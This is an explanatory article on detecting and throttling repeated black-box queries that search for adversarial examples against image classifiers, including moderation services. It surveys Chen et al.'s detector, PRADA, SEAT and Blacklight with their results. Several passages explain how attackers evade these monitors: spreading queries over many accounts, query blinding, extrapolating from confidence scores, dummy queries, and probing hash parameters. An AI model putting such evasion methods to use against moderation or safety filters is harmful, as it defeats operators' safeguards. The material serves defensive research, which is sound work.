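# Detecting and throttling repeated queries that search for a classifier's errors

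## How repeated queries find a classifier's errors, and what a service can record

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph, or "allowed" or "breaks the policy" for a message. Many companies run classifiers as online services. A moderation endpoint, for example, receives text or images and reports whether they break a policy. Its users have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine those outputs.

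An attacker needs only black-box access to find a classifier's errors. In a query-based attack, the attacker searches for a misclassified input by sending many queries, using the answers to earlier ones to choose each new one. In a stateful defence, the operator records past queries and uses that record to judge each new one. Most research on both attacks and defences concerns images. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and covered only image classifiers because researchers have studied those most.

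### Why the attacker sends many nearby queries

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but gets a wrong label. For a classifier f and an original image x with correct label y, an image x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker allows. A common choice is ε = 0.05 on a scale where each colour value of each pixel runs from 0 to 1. If the distance is the largest change to any single value, no value may change by more than a twentieth of its range, and a dog still looks like a dog. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one.

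An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error, and change the image in that direction. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the direction by querying the service, and how much each query reveals depends on what the service returns. It may return only the verdict, which is called hard-label feedback, or also a confidence number, which is called score feedback and lets the attacker see that a change has lowered the classifier's confidence even when the verdict stays the same.

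With scores, the measurement is simple. A well-known attack called NES adds n different patterns of faint random noise, u₁ to uₙ, to the current image, sends all n versions, and averages the patterns, giving more weight to those that did more damage:

estimated gradient = (1/σn) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ, y) · uᵢ

Here σ sets the strength of the noise, and L is a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The attacker moves the image a little in the estimated direction and starts again. If the service returns only a label, the same method needs more queries, because the attacker must first estimate a score. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes this hard-label method, which samples further points around each noisy version of the image and uses the fraction that receive a given label in place of the confidence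 score. With the default settings of 4 noisy versions and 50 samples around each, a single step takes 200 queries, all within a few thousandths of the current image in each pixel value.

Other attacks follow the boundary between two labels. The attacker starts with an image that has the wrong label, such as a photograph of a cat, and tests points on the straight line between it and the original dog image, halving the interval each time to find where the label changes. The search then alternates between a small random step along the boundary and a small step towards the dog image, keeping only moves that preserve the wrong label. The halving alone produces very similar queries, since after ten rounds the interval is about a thousandth of its original length.

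Searching for a classifier's errors now takes far fewer queries than it used to. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, put the number between a thousand and a million. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, ran an untargeted hard-label attack at ε = 0.05 on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images into ImageNet's thousand categories. The attack succeeded on 66% of images within 100 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. The same version of the attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images on four commercial image-labelling services, averaging about 20 queries per success.

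Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) still write in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that hard-label attacks often need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries. The two accounts are compatible because the number of queries depends heavily on the task. Against an ImageNet model trained to resist small changes, the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on only about half of the images within 1,000 queries, and they acknowledge that targeted attacks are harder. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can also succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, while a moderation classifier may have only one, so the figure of 20 queries does not apply directly to moderation. Still, it means that an operator cannot count on seeing thousands of queries before a search succeeds.

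### The trace in the sequence

Each of the 200 queries in an NES step is a picture of a dog with some faint noise, which cameras and image compression also produce. A stateless defence examines each input separately, so it can use only the information in that one picture. Chen and colleagues point out that attempts to recognise adversarial inputs one at a time have mostly failed, and they proposed looking for the process of making an adversarial example instead.

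That process leaves a trace because successive queries lie close together. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this: each step moves the image only slightly, and the attacker has to sample points around the current image to choose the step. Li and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker bound by the budget must submit at least two images separated by a small difference. If two images both lie within ε of the same original, they lie within 2ε of each other, whichever algorithm produced them. Queries from the early part of a boundary search can lie far outside the budget, so this guarantees only that the sequence contains a close pair somewhere.

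A sequence of queries is an attack because each query depends on earlier answers. Most detectors measure how similar the queries are, but legitimate users send similar queries too. Lee and colleagues give the example of stills from a surveillance camera, where one frame hardly differs from the next. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises defences that compare an incoming query with each stored query in turn for the same reason, since harmless inputs are sometimes unexpectedly similar. Similarity is therefore good evidence of a search only where ordinary traffic is varied.

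### One query through a stateful defence

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) divides a stateful defence into a classifier, a feature extractor, a query store, a similarity procedure and an action function. The classifier is the model the operator wants to protect, and the other parts stand in front of it.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog. The feature extractor turns it into a shorter description. In some designs this is a list of numbers from a neural network, and in others it is a set of hashes, which are short codes calculated from pieces of the image. The similarity procedure compares the description with those of past queries, which are kept in the query store, and outputs the distance to the closest one or the average distance to several of the closest. It also adds the new description to the store. The action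 function then checks whether the distance is below the similarity threshold, which would mean the new query is too similar to a stored one. This photograph is unlike anything in the store, so the service runs the classifier and returns "dog".

A second later the same dog image arrives with faint noise added. Its description matches the one just stored closely enough to cross the threshold, which is called a collision. The service withholds the label, so the attacker does not learn whether the noise helped. Unless the operator disguises the collision, however, the attacker learns that it happened. This is useful to an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind or one that adjusts to the defence's reactions.

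According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the designs differ mainly in the feature extractor. Chen and colleagues argue against skipping the extractor and storing the images themselves. A slight rotation changes almost every pixel, so a pixel-by-pixel distance would miss a near-copy that any person would recognise. Whole images also take up more space, and keeping users' uploads longer than necessary puts their privacy at risk. Besides the input, a service can record the account, the time, and the label or scores it sent back. Lee and colleagues use the returned scores as evidence in their detector.

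### Accounts, stores and actions

The query store can be kept per account or for the whole service. With a per-account store, the operator compares each query only with earlier ones from the same user. This means fewer comparisons, and two strangers who upload the same news photograph are not matched with each other. However, one attacker can divide queries among many accounts, known as Sybil accounts. If 1,000 queries are spread evenly over 100 accounts, each account's record contains only ten. Chen and colleagues, whose 2019 detector kept per-account records, assumed that opening each account requires something such as a valid credit card or phone number, and counted how many accounts an attacker would use up. Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker has many accounts and internet addresses and continues from another one after a ban.

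A service-wide store removes the benefit of splitting the search, since every query is checked against the same record. It also fills faster. Because storage is limited, Li and colleagues expect the operator to empty the store in their design every day or two, after which new queries can't be matched to the attacker's earlier ones.

After a collision, a service usually bans the account or rejects the query. Banning makes sense where accounts are hard to obtain, but rejection is better where they are easy to obtain, because it denies the attacker the answer whichever account sent the query. Rejection is also milder for a legitimate user whose query collides by accident, since they lose one answer but keep the account. An operator can also slow an account with a rate limit, which caps the number of queries it may send in a given time and requires no measure of similarity.

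### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce a misclassified input within a set query limit. The rate means little unless the limit is also reported. Liu and colleagues' success rate on ResNet-50 rises from 66% to 97.5% when the limit increases from 100 queries to 1,000, and Feng and colleagues allow 100,000. Papers also tend to average query counts over successful attacks only, so a weak attack that succeeds on a few easy images can appear to need few queries.

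The detection rate is the share of attack queries that the defence catches, or the share of whole attacks where the text says so. If the defence flags only one query in a 1,000-query attack before the attacker succeeds, the detection rate is 100% counted by attacks but 0.1% counted by queries. Li and colleagues report both, as the attack detection rate and attack query coverage respectively. The rate by attacks is the more useful measure if one flag closes an account and accounts are expensive. Coverage matters far more against someone with a hundred spare accounts, because every query that isn't rejected returns an answer.

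The false positive rate is the share of legitimate queries that the defence wrongly flags. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million legitimate queries a day would flag a thousand of them. The rate also depends on which queries are used to represent legitimate traffic. Chen and colleagues set their threshold by assuming that a user submits the images of a standard training set in random order. These images are mostly unrelated, so a rate measured this way probably understates the false positives for a service whose customers send video frames or retouched versions of one picture. Some later work classifies whole sequences instead of single queries, so its false positive rates are not comparable with per-query rates.

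### Attacks that leave no sequence

None of this helps against an attacker who doesn't need to search on the service. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to mislead one model also misleads another model trained for the same task. The attacker can therefore prepare the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and send the result to the target once. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-query attack and say that their monitoring cannot detect it, by definition. Their undefended classifier mislabelled 7.8% of ordinary test images, and 73.8% after they had altered the images on a second network to cause any error. When the altered images had to produce a particular wrong label, 18.8% did. Both networks had learned from the same training images, which favours the attacker.

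A good surrogate is not always available. Lee and colleagues note that its training data must closely resemble the target's and that building one for a complex model is expensive. An attacker who builds the surrogate by querying the target still sends queries that the service can record. For text moderation, though, anyone can download guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise content that breaks a policy.

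Chen and colleagues note that a stateful defence protects only against searches for an error near a chosen image. An attacker who will accept any error can send unrelated images until the classifier misclassifies one. With a classifier that is 92% accurate, this takes about 13 tries on average.

Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks, which fall between a full search and a single prepared query. These attacks use a surrogate to find a promising starting point, then query the target to complete the attack. Liu and colleagues instead derive starting points from the statistics of the image itself, which requires no surrogate and no queries. One version of their attack succeeded on 37% of the ImageNet images within ten queries.

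## The first detector: distances between queries from one account

Chen and colleagues believed their 2019 detector was the first to use past queries to catch someone making an adversarial example. It stores each account's queries separately, and the operator closes an account when a new query is too close to many of its earlier ones. The detector did well in tests, but those results depended on how many queries the attacks of 2019 used, and it did worse against later attacks.

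### How the detector measures similarity

The feature extractor is a neural network called a similarity encoder. It turns each image into 256 numbers, the coordinates of a point, and the distance between two points represents how different the two images are. A slightly rotated copy of a dog photograph should be closer to the original than a photograph of something else would be.

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. They started from a network that already classified these pictures with 76% accuracy, replaced its last layer, and trained the result to reduce a quantity known as a contrastive loss:

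L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Each e is the encoder's output for one image. The pair eᵢ and eₚ comes from an image and a copy altered in one of eight ways, such as a small shift, a rotation, added noise or a change in brightness, while eⱼ and eₙ come from two different images. The first term grows with the distance between an image and its copy, so training brings them closer together. The second term penalises different images that are closer together than the margin m, which Chen and colleagues set to √10, or about 3.16. If two different images are 2 apart, the term adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, and beyond 3.16 it adds nothing. Without this cut-off, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing different images further apart.

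When an account sends a new query q, the detector finds the k stored queries that lie closest to it and averages their distances:

mean distance = (1/k) · Σ ‖E(q) − E(qᵢ)‖

Here E is the encoder, and q₁ to qₖ are the nearest queries in that account's store. The detector flags the query if the mean falls below the similarity threshold. Chen and colleagues chose k = 50. Averaging over 50 neighbours makes the detector less likely to flag a customer who uploads five versions of one holiday photograph, because the fifth version has only four close neighbours and the other 46 distances keep the mean high. But the detector can't assess an account until the account's store holds 50 queries.

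Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the randomly ordered training images. At this rate, the threshold rises steeply as k grows to about 50 and only slowly after that. A higher threshold forces an attacker to space queries further apart, so raising k was worthwhile only up to about 50 neighbours. Feng and colleagues, who later attacked the detector, give the resulting threshold as 1.44, less than half the margin m.

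The training set contains 50,000 images, so at a rate of 0.1%, a customer who submits all of them would receive 50 flags. If the operator bans at the first flag, that customer loses the account long before submitting the whole set. Chen and colleagues concede that a real service may need a lower rate, but note that some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples accepted about 5%.

After the detector flags an account, the operator clears the account's store and bans the user, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The delay makes it harder for the user to tell which query triggered the flag. A toolkit for the MindSpore machine-learning framework includes a version of the detector. Its *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.black.similarity_detector* cites the 2019 paper and describes a class that rejects queries closely resembling earlier ones.

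### One detection for every 51 queries

Chen and colleagues first ran two attacks with their default settings against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Both attacks received only labels and had to produce a particular wrong label with a perturbation of at most ε = 0.05. Each attack continued after a detection, as if the attacker had opened a new account. Both succeeded every time. NES needed about 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between two labels, needed about 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. An attacker would therefore have needed thousands of accounts to produce a single adversarial example with NES, and nearly 300 with the Boundary Attack.

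Dividing queries by detections gives 51.0 for NES and 51.1 for the Boundary Attack. The two attacks work very differently, yet they set off the detector equally often, because it could not have fired more often than it did. Each detection empties the store, the next 50 queries refill it, and the 51st is the first that the detector can judge. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, wrote this ceiling as a formula:

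D ≤ ⌊Q / (k + 1)⌋

D is the number of detections, Q is the number of queries, and the brackets mean rounding down. For example, ten queries with k = 3 can produce at most two detections.

Li and colleagues say the store is cleared because comparing queries takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues say instead that a banned attacker returns under a new account, and the operator doesn't know that the two accounts belong to the same person. Their explanation fits the design better, because a per-account detector would have no history for the new account even if comparisons took no computation.

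The detector effectively allows each account about 50 related queries. An attacker who knows k could leave every account after the 50th query and never trigger a ban. The Boundary Attack would then use about 295 accounts, almost the same number as before. Since the service answers nearly all of the queries, the detector does little to lengthen the search, and the number of accounts needed grows with the number of queries the attack uses. Even at its best, the detector flags only 1 in 51 of the attack's queries, or about 2%. This is why Li and colleagues consider the design vulnerable to a persistent attacker with many accounts.

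Zheng and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of queries in their experiments. They tested the detector, again with k = 50 and a 0.1% threshold, against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes someone else's classifier do a different job. The attacker calculates a frame to put around each picture so that a classifier trained on everyday objects will, for example, sort photographs of skin lesions. Calculating the frame takes thousands of similar queries, and the detector made 83% to 97% of the detections that the ceiling allows.

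In one of these tests, the attacker sent 43,680 queries and triggered 805 detections. When the attacker first prepared the frame on another model and used the service only to refine it, the attack reached nearly the same accuracy with 4,680 queries and triggered 78 detections. The detector still made 85% of the possible detections, so most of the drop came from sending fewer queries. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to evade the detector.

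According to Li and colleagues, the encoder is so complex to train that Chen and colleagues could use the detector only on small pictures. Zheng and colleagues did train one for full-sized ImageNet photographs, but it correctly judged whether two pictures were similar only about 63% of the time. The high detection rates probably result more from the attack's nearly identical queries than from the quality of the encoder, and they are weak evidence of how well it would handle queries that an attacker has deliberately varied.

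The detector also becomes less effective as attacks need fewer queries. A search of 1,000 queries uses about 20 accounts, while a search that ends within 50 queries uses only one, which the operator never bans. The attack by Liu and colleagues needs about 20 queries per success, so on average it would stay within that limit, although its untargeted task was easier than the one in the 2019 tests. Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that two existing attacks needed an average of only two or three accounts against this detector.

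### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Their method, query blinding, works because an accurate classifier usually gives similar answers to an image and a moderately altered copy. To learn the label of an image x, an attacker can send a copy that is randomly brightened, rotated or shifted, and treat the answer as the answer for x. If the copies differ enough from one another, the queries no longer lie close together. In general, a blinding function turns x into one or more altered images, and a revealing function estimates the classifier's output f(x) from its answers to those images.

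The alterations have to be strong enough to hide the search but weak enough to keep the answers informative. Chen and colleagues first tried mild ones. NES succeeded in 55% of attempts when they varied the brightness, in 7% when they rotated the image, and in none when they added Gaussian noise (random noise that follows a bell curve). None of these alterations hid the search, since the detector still fired once every 51 queries. The brightness version drew only 264 detections, compared with 6,377 for the unmodified attack, because its search was shorter. The attacker had also reduced the samples behind each estimated score from 50 to 2, and a successful search now took about 13,500 queries. This shorter search cut the number of accounts to less than a twentieth.

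The encoder helped the detector catch attacks that used stronger alterations. Chen and colleagues ran the same attacks against a simplified detector that measured distances between raw pixel values. When they varied the brightness more strongly, the simplified detector made 60 detections before an attack succeeded, and the one with the encoder made 481. The encoder had been trained on brightness changes, so it still placed the altered copies close together, whereas a uniform change in brightness produces a large distance between raw pixel values.

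The most effective blinding used an auto-encoder, a neural network that takes an image and produces a new version of it. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to produce versions that differed strongly from one another but kept the original's label. With this network, NES succeeded in 76% of attempts and triggered 97 detections on average, or one for every 138 queries, so the blinding hid part of the search. The simplified detector detected it only 12 times.

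The table shows the main results for the full detector. The query and detection counts are averages over successful attempts, and the last column is their ratio.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| NES, strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
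| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Hybrid attack with a surrogate | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

Blinding helped the Boundary Attack much less than it helped NES. With the auto-encoder, the detector fired on a smaller share of queries, but the attack needed more than twice as many, so the number of detections fell only from 288 to 240. With brightness changes, the attack succeeded in just 2% of attempts. The Boundary Attack adjusts its step size to its estimate of the shape of the border between labels. The altered images distorted that estimate, so the steps became too small to make progress.

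The hybrid attack avoided sending images close to the original by sampling points further away. It trained a small surrogate model on the returned labels and used that model to prepare the adversarial example. Chen and colleagues helped the attacker by supplying the best sampling distance and accepting any wrong label, but the attack still failed most of the time.

Chen and colleagues concluded that query blinding could weaken the detector but not defeat it. That fits their results, but the best attack they found would have needed 97 accounts, and a better one might need fewer. They had trained the auto-encoder to produce large differences in pixel values, without trying to mislead a similarity encoder, and they suggested that training it against imitation encoders might work better. The operator keeps the real encoder secret. Each ban reveals a little about it, but they expected that an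 attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn enough this way.

### Confidence scores and prepared images

In all these tests, the service returns only a label. For services that also return confidence scores, Chen and colleagues describe a way around their own detector. The attacker sends two images that lie some distance from x in the same random direction, one slightly further than the other, and extrapolates from their scores to estimate the score at x. This works because neural networks are often almost linear over short distances. Averaging over several directions improves the estimate. Chen and colleagues confirmed that this method let the score-based version of NES succeed against the detector, and they left a defence to future work. An operator who relies on this design has good reason to return labels without scores.

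Chen and colleagues combined the detector with ensemble adversarial training to defend against adversarial examples that an attacker prepares entirely on another model. In this training, the operator trains the classifier on adversarial examples made with several models. It cut the success rate of their untargeted transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the same as the retrained classifier's 14.6% error rate on unaltered images. But retraining had nearly doubled that error rate, so legitimate users would get more wrong classifications. The Boundary Attack still succeeded against the retrained classifier in 95% of attempts, but it triggered 391 detections on average, so the operator would need both defences.

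### PRADA and SEAT: detecting attempts to copy a model

Even the combined defence relies on the attacker not having the model. In model extraction, an attacker trains a substitute on a service's answers, either to get a free copy of a commercial model or to use as a surrogate. Detecting extraction can therefore make a surrogate harder to build.

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector for extraction a year before Chen and colleagues published theirs. PRADA's detector also examines the distances between one client's queries, but small distances alone do not trigger an alarm. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary client's queries to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An attacker who mixes real images with synthetic ones, placed at chosen distances from earlier queries, produces spikes in that distribution.

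For each new query, PRADA calculates the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same label. To save memory, it compares the new query with only a selection of past ones. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a normal distribution. The test returns a number W between 0 and 1. A low W indicates a poor fit, and PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a set threshold.

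PRADA detected two extraction attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits after 120 to 140 queries, soon after they switched from real to synthetic images. It detected a third attack after 5,560 queries, because that attack began with 5,000 random images. PRADA raised no false alarms on simulated ordinary clients.

PRADA worked less well on traffic signs. One attack spaced its synthetic images so widely that their distances looked normal, and PRADA missed it at the setting that produced no false alarms. A stricter setting caught the attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign 30 times while approaching it. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, PRADA may not suit every service.

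An attacker can also evade PRADA by adding dummy queries that make the distances look normal again. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes about three to ten dummy queries for each attack query. In one case, 1,600 attack queries needed 14,274 dummy queries. They calculated these numbers from the distances alone, without generating the images, and several simple ways of making suitable images failed, so they regard the estimate as a minimum.

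Chen and colleagues criticise PRADA for this weakness and for measuring distances between raw pixel values, which leaves it open to query blinding. Dummy queries are less useful against their own detector because it considers only the 50 nearest stored queries. Unrelated images therefore do not change the mean distance unless there are enough of them to push older queries out of the limited store.

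How well PRADA works also depends on how attackers choose their queries. *D-ADD*, a 2025 paper on model stealing, explains that PRADA assumes a malicious account's queries come from clearly different distributions. This is true of attacks that combine original images with synthesised ones, but *D-ADD* reports that PRADA is insensitive to later copying methods such as KnockoffNets.

In *SEAT*, Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) used a similarity encoder to detect model extraction. Wagner is the only author the paper shares with the 2019 detector. For that earlier detector, Chen and colleagues had suggested strengthening the encoder by training it against an auto-encoder built to fool it. SEAT likewise uses adversarial training, which prepares a network for inputs designed to mislead it. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), SEAT relies on extraction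 queries differing from ordinary queries in how similar they are to one another. The survey also notes that defences based on adversarial training can require extra computation and careful calibration.

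## Blacklight: hashed fingerprints compared across the whole service

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight for services where new accounts are easy to open, so it uses a service-wide query store and rejects queries that collide instead of banning accounts. When they tested the 2019 detector against an attacker who opened a new account after every ban, it caught only 6 of the 328 queries in one attack, and the answers to the other 322 were enough for the attack to succeed.

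Li and colleagues also considered sending attackers false answers. They decided against it because it takes more computation and requires the operator to make sure that no useful answer reaches the attacker. Rejection is simpler, but it stops a search only if the defence detects nearly all of the queries.

The operator could run the 2019 detector with a single store of queries from all users, but it would be far too slow. With a million stored queries, the detector took 12 seconds to check one small CIFAR-10 picture, while the classifier needed 50 milliseconds. Comparing a full-sized ImageNet photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes.

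### From pixels to 50 hashes

Blacklight avoids these comparisons by using a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The same input always gives the same number, the slightest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly recover the input from the number. Blacklight hashes many small, overlapping pieces of each image, so a near-copy still shares most of its hashes with the original. Hashing the whole image at once would catch only exact copies.

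Blacklight first divides each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by 50 and drops the remainder. This removes most tiny changes. The classifier still receives the original image. Next, Blacklight lays the rows of the image end to end and slides a window along them, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values, or 50 for ImageNet photographs and for handwritten digits, which have large black backgrounds. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 windows. Blacklight hashes each window and keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in any one stored fingerprint, it rejects the query.

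Suppose an image had only ten values, the window covered three of them, and the fingerprint kept four hashes, with rejection at more than two matches. The original image and a copy with faint noise might look like this:

- Original: 212, 148, 118, 12, 64, 71, 160, 183, 90, 27, which rounds to 4 2 2 0 1 1 3 3 1 0
- Copy: 214, 151, 116, 15, 66, 70, 163, 181, 93, 25, which rounds to 4 3 2 0 1 1 3 3 1 0

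The noise changed every value, but only the second, which went from 148 to 151, crossed a rounding boundary. The table lists the eight windows, with invented two-digit numbers in place of real hashes.

| Window | Original | Hash | Copy | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 2 2 | 71 | 4 3 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 2 2 0 | 38 | 3 2 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 2 0 1 | 94 | 2 0 1 | 94 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 | 15 | 0 1 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 1 3 | 62 | 1 1 3 | 62 |
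| 6 | 1 3 3 | 87 | 1 3 3 | 87 |
| 7 | 3 3 1 | 29 | 3 3 1 | 29 |
| 8 | 3 1 0 | 53 | 3 1 0 | 53 |

Six of the eight hashes are unchanged. The four largest are 94, 87, 71 and 62 for the original and 94, 90, 87 and 62 for the copy. Three of the four match, so Blacklight would reject the copy.

Keeping the largest hashes is a way of sampling the windows. Because the rule is fixed, two near-copies end up with mostly the same sample, which would not happen if Blacklight picked windows at random for each image. An attacker can't predict the sample, however, because Blacklight mixes a secret random number, called a salt, into each hash. It also adds a secret random image s to the query x before rounding:

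rounded value = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋

This puts the rounding boundaries in a different place for each pixel, so an attacker doesn't know which values a small change would move across a boundary.

### How close two queries must be

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues calculated how the chance of a match depends on the number of windows that differ. If two images each have N windows and D of them differ, then

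chance of rejection ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The right-hand side is the chance that 50 windows drawn at random include more than 25 unchanged ones. It came close to the frequencies Li and colleagues measured. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the chance is almost 100% when a tenth of the windows differ, about 44% when half do, and below 0.1% when 70% do.

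By a rough calculation, shifting every value by between one and two levels out of 255 is enough to change half of the windows, because a window stays the same only if none of its 20 values crosses a boundary. The usual budget of ε = 0.05 allows a shift of nearly 13 levels, which would leave almost no window unchanged, so the budget alone does not force an attacker's queries to collide. Blacklight depends on attackers sending queries much closer together than the budget requires, as the attacks of the time did. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

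### Speed and storage

Blacklight keeps an index that lists, for each hash, the stored queries that contained it, so it does not have to compare a new fingerprint with each stored one in turn. It looks up the new query's 50 hashes and finds the stored query that shares the most of them. In the tests, the lookup time did not grow as the store filled. With a million stored queries, Blacklight checked a CIFAR-10 picture in 4 to 8 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent calculating hashes. With a graphics processor, the check took 0.4 milliseconds, or 20 milliseconds for an ImageNet photograph.

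A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so a million of them fit in 2 gigabytes. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day. At that volume, one day's fingerprints would need about 480 gigabytes, not counting the index.

Hashing also limits what the operator keeps about its users. The operator doesn't need to store the pictures or the names of the accounts that sent them, and nobody can rebuild a photograph from 50 hashes. The operator can still fingerprint a photograph it already has and check whether someone has sent it, but only until it empties the store. The first version of the design also renews the hash salt at each reset.

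### Results against eight attacks

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four sets of images: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran eight attacks on each, including two forms of NES, the Boundary Attack and three faster attacks derived from it. Every attack had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label within 100,000 queries. The attacker started from 1,000 different images in each case, or 500 for ImageNet, and kept sending queries after every rejection.

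Blacklight detected every attack, and no attacker succeeded. It first detected seven of the eight attacks after two to eight queries on average, and caught at least 96.8% of their queries. The Boundary Attack took 18 to 42 queries to detect. On three of the four image sets, Blacklight caught only about 64% of this attack's queries, because the attack approaches the original slowly and its early queries lie further apart. The attack still failed, even with a million queries. The queries Blacklight missed probably came mostly from early in the search, while the fingerprints of the fine adjustments near the end matched those of earlier queries.

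Some of these zeros mean little, because the label-only form of NES succeeded on just 1% of the digits and 20% of the ImageNet photographs even without a defence. CIFAR-10 is the better test, since all eight attacks succeeded there at least 89% of the time without a defence. Li and colleagues also used it to compare Blacklight with the 2019 detector and PRADA, again letting the attacker switch accounts after each ban. The ranges cover the eight attacks.

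| Defence | Queries before first detection | Attack queries caught | Success of persistent attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector | 52–54 | 1.0–2.1% | 85–100% |
| PRADA | 111–115 | 0.8–0.9% | 85–100% |
| Blacklight | 2–25 | 64.4–99.4% | 0% |

The attacks succeeded exactly as often against the two older detectors as they did with no defence. That comparison assumes free accounts, though.

These results come from the version that Li and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2022, which also adds a small test on text classifiers. The first version, from June 2020, covers five attacks with 100 starting images each (50 for ImageNet), and some of its numbers differ slightly. For example, it has Blacklight catching 68.8% of the Boundary Attack's queries on CIFAR-10, with 28 queries before the first detection, compared with 64.4% and 25 queries in the 2022 version.

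### Legitimate users who send similar images

Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the test images. Li and colleagues then tried harder cases. They collected 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words, and Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 0.37% of them, with a high of 1.01% for "snail". The rate was 1.74% on frames from YouTube videos of faces.

They had removed exact duplicates first, about 1,000 for each search word and 33,000 among the video frames. A real service would receive those too, and Blacklight would reject a popular picture every time another user forwarded it. This would add about 1.3 percentage points to the false positive rate for the Flickr photographs. An operator could avoid the problem by recording its verdicts and returning the same verdict for an exact copy, which gives an attacker no new information.

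The false positive rate depends heavily on the kind of hash. Perceptual hashes, which many companies use to find copies of known images, stay similar when someone crops or recolours a picture. When Li and colleagues replaced their fingerprint with a perceptual hash called dhash, it flagged more than 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

### PIHA and IIoT-SDA

Choi, Shin and Choi (2023), in *PIHA*, nevertheless built their detector on a perceptual hash they designed themselves. According to Feng and colleagues, PIHA smooths the image, converts its colours to a format that separates brightness from hue, and calculates the hash from the local texture of each block. Like Blacklight, it keeps one store for the whole service and rejects queries that collide. Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues (2022), in *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting*, adapted the 2019 design to a classifier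 that recognises malicious software on industrial devices. Feng and colleagues call this detector IIoT-SDA. It arranges a program's bytes in a grid, turns the grid into a list of numbers with a neural network, and compares that list with those of the 11 nearest queries from the same account. It rejects queries instead of banning the account, and attackers can still evade it by switching accounts. Esmaeili and colleagues report a detection rate of 93.1%.

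### Attacks designed to avoid a match

Li and colleagues also tried to defeat Blacklight by adding noise to the attack queries, or by shifting, rotating and enlarging them. These changes made many of the attacks fail even without a defence, and Blacklight detected all the others.

A more careful attacker changes at least one rounded value in every window, so that no hash matches. To do this, the attacker sends pairs of nearly identical images and works out the rounding step and window size by seeing which pairs Blacklight rejects. With the secret image switched off, this attack succeeded up to 25% of the time. With it on, the attack never succeeded, even when Li and colleagues gave the attacker the rounding step and window size. In that last test, the queries got past Blacklight, but the changes were so large that the attacker could no longer tell from the answers how to adjust the image.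 Li and colleagues concluded that an attacker must choose between avoiding detection and making progress.

Blacklight did worse when attackers could make larger changes to the image. When the limit on changes was three times its usual size, Blacklight detected 75% of Boundary Attacks on CIFAR-10 and 55% of attacks by HopSkipJump, a faster descendant. Lowering the threshold from 25 matches to 15 raised these rates to 100% and 80%, with a false positive rate of 0.74%.

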